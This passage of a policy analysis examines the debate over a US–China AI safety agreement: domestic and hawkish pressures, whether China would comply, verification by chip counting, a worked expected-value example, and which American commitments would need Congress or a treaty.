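Domestic pressure more plausibly explains the Accord and Trump's change of tone. Both came after the resignation, the laboratories' slowdowns and the letters, and neither was part of the bargain with China. The causes are still hard to separate, because the companies and their critics were asking for shared rules at the same time. On September 23 Amodei and Altman told the Security Council that AI had become a threat to global security. The next evening Altman, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Jensen Huang of Nvidia and Elon Musk attended the state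 dinner for Xi, where they could put their views to Trump in person. Industry leaders were not united, and Roytburg counted Zuckerberg among those less convinced by the proposals for new rules.

Pressure from hawks may also explain why the United States neither offered chips nor accepted limits on American models in the agreements. Either concession would have angered Moolenaar and many other Republicans just before an election. But Trump opposed regulation and would have rejected limits anyway, so the hawks' influence is clearest on chips.

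### The dispute over whether a deal with China could hold

Hawks believe China would sign limits on AI and then evade them. They point to the smuggling of Nvidia chips, the copying of American models described in Kratsios's memo, and the Communist Party's control over the companies that would have to comply. They can also cite the 2015 agreement between Xi and President Obama that neither government would steal commercial secrets by hacking. American officials later accused China of resuming the practice.

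Chip smuggling shows that Chinese buyers can move large quantities of hardware without the United States noticing in time. Enforcing an agreement that limited computing power would require detecting the same kind of activity. The smuggling does not breach an agreement, since China never promised to respect American export controls.

The hawks add that a breach of an agreed limit by an American company would probably become public sooner than one by a Chinese company, because American developers face employees who resign in protest, legislators who demand documents, and a free press. Bessent made the related argument on CNBC that an American lead was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks. The United States would lose that defence if it kept to a limit that China evaded.

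Supporters of a deal reply that verification, such as counting chips, can replace trust. The 17 senators asked for technical means of checking from the start. Amodei proposed to the Security Council that governments begin with small agreements every country could accept, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons. They would then build ways to check each other's compliance, and later a global alert system. Under this plan, an early failure would do little harm, and governments would have tested their methods before relying on them for anything important.

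They also argue that China has its own reasons to comply. The House Democrats wrote that "our nations are also vulnerable to the same AI risks", and analysts told ABC News that terrorist attacks using AI would endanger both countries. Even an untrustworthy government has reason to avoid a disaster on its own territory. But a government may want protection from the danger and still expect to manage it better than its rival. Sarah Kreps, who directs the Tech Policy Institute at Cornell University, told ABC News that both sides want to avoid a catastrophe but also value AI for competition, which makes it "very difficult to take aggressive action together".

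An example with invented numbers shows why people can agree about China's honesty and still disagree about a deal. Suppose the United States gains 10 points from a limit on training frontier models if both countries keep it, and loses 40 points if China evades it undetected. If p is the probability of undetected evasion, the expected value of the deal is 10(1 − p) − 40p, which is positive only when p is below 20 percent.

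A safety advocate who thinks an unrestrained race could be catastrophic might value the same limit at 40 points. For the advocate, the deal is worth having whenever p is below 50 percent. If the hawk and the advocate both put p at 30 percent, the hawk should reject the deal and the advocate should accept it. Better verification can make the deal worth accepting for both by reducing p below 20 percent.

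The same calculation shows why the incident channel was easy to accept. If the channel is worth 3 points when both countries use it honestly, and minus 1 point when China stays silent and the United States is falsely reassured, it is worth having unless p is above 75 percent.

Verification would be politically difficult in the United States because companies, as well as hawks, would dislike foreign inspections of American data centres. Open-weight models are another difficulty, because nobody can recall one after its release. The House Democrats wanted to discuss the spread of advanced AI to third parties, but China has been courting developing countries with open models. At the Security Council, Pakistan, a founding member of China's new organisation, warned that safety measures "must not become instruments of denial of technology". China may therefore regard some American safety proposals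 as disguised export controls.

Beijing also has reasons to doubt American promises, since Biden's dialogue on AI lapsed after one meeting. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) reported analysts' view that new chip curbs and changing politics in Washington threatened the improvement in relations. The United States could also break a promise that Trump meant to keep, because Congress or a successor could undo it. An agreement approved by Congress would therefore be more credible to China, though harder to reach.

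### When a stronger agreement would need approval

A dialogue needs no vote in Congress, because it only requires the two governments to attend and the president controls American diplomacy. An incident channel is similar. Berkowitz noted that some people had compared it to the Cold War hotline between Washington and Moscow. The 1963 agreement that created the hotline took effect on signature, without going to the Senate.

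Domestic approval begins to matter when the United States promises something that the executive branch cannot do by itself.

| American promise | What it would need at home |
|---|---|
| Hold talks with China | The president's decision |
| Report AI incidents that the government already knows about | The president's decision |
| Report every serious incident at an American developer | The companies' cooperation, or a legal duty on them to tell the government |
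| Sell China more advanced chips | A change in export rules, unless Congress bans the sales |
| Accept binding limits on military AI that significantly restrict American forces or weapons | A treaty or an act of Congress |
| Make American developers test their models or obey limits on training | New legislation, whatever form the international agreement takes |

The third row presents the first real difficulty, because the government cannot tell China about an incident that a company has not disclosed. California's SB 53 requires large developers to report incidents to the state, but no federal law does the same. Trump could perhaps use the Defense Production Act to require reporting, as Biden did in 2023. That would avoid a vote in Congress, but it would revive part of Biden's order, which Trump cancelled.

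The Arms Control and Disarmament Act of 1961 restricts the agreements the executive branch can make on military AI. The executive branch may not commit the United States to limit its forces or weapons "in a militarily significant manner" except by treaty or with the authority of an act of Congress. Bessent's understanding is too informal to create such a commitment. A binding ban on weapons that choose their own targets probably would create one, although lawyers could argue about whether a rule on how soldiers use a weapon limits the weapon itself.

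The formal agreement that Cantwell and her colleagues requested would fall in the last row of the table if it required American companies to do anything. Seventeen signatures are far short of the 67 votes a treaty needs, even in the more Democratic Senate that meets in January 2027. Other senators might have supported the request without signing, and some who signed might reject the actual terms, particularly if China wanted chips in return.

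Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami, where they also have to settle tariff cuts and the future of their trade truce. The companies' deadline for hiring auditors falls about two weeks later. Any promise Trump makes there about the safety of American models will therefore rest on voluntary commitments that the companies will not yet have had to carry out.
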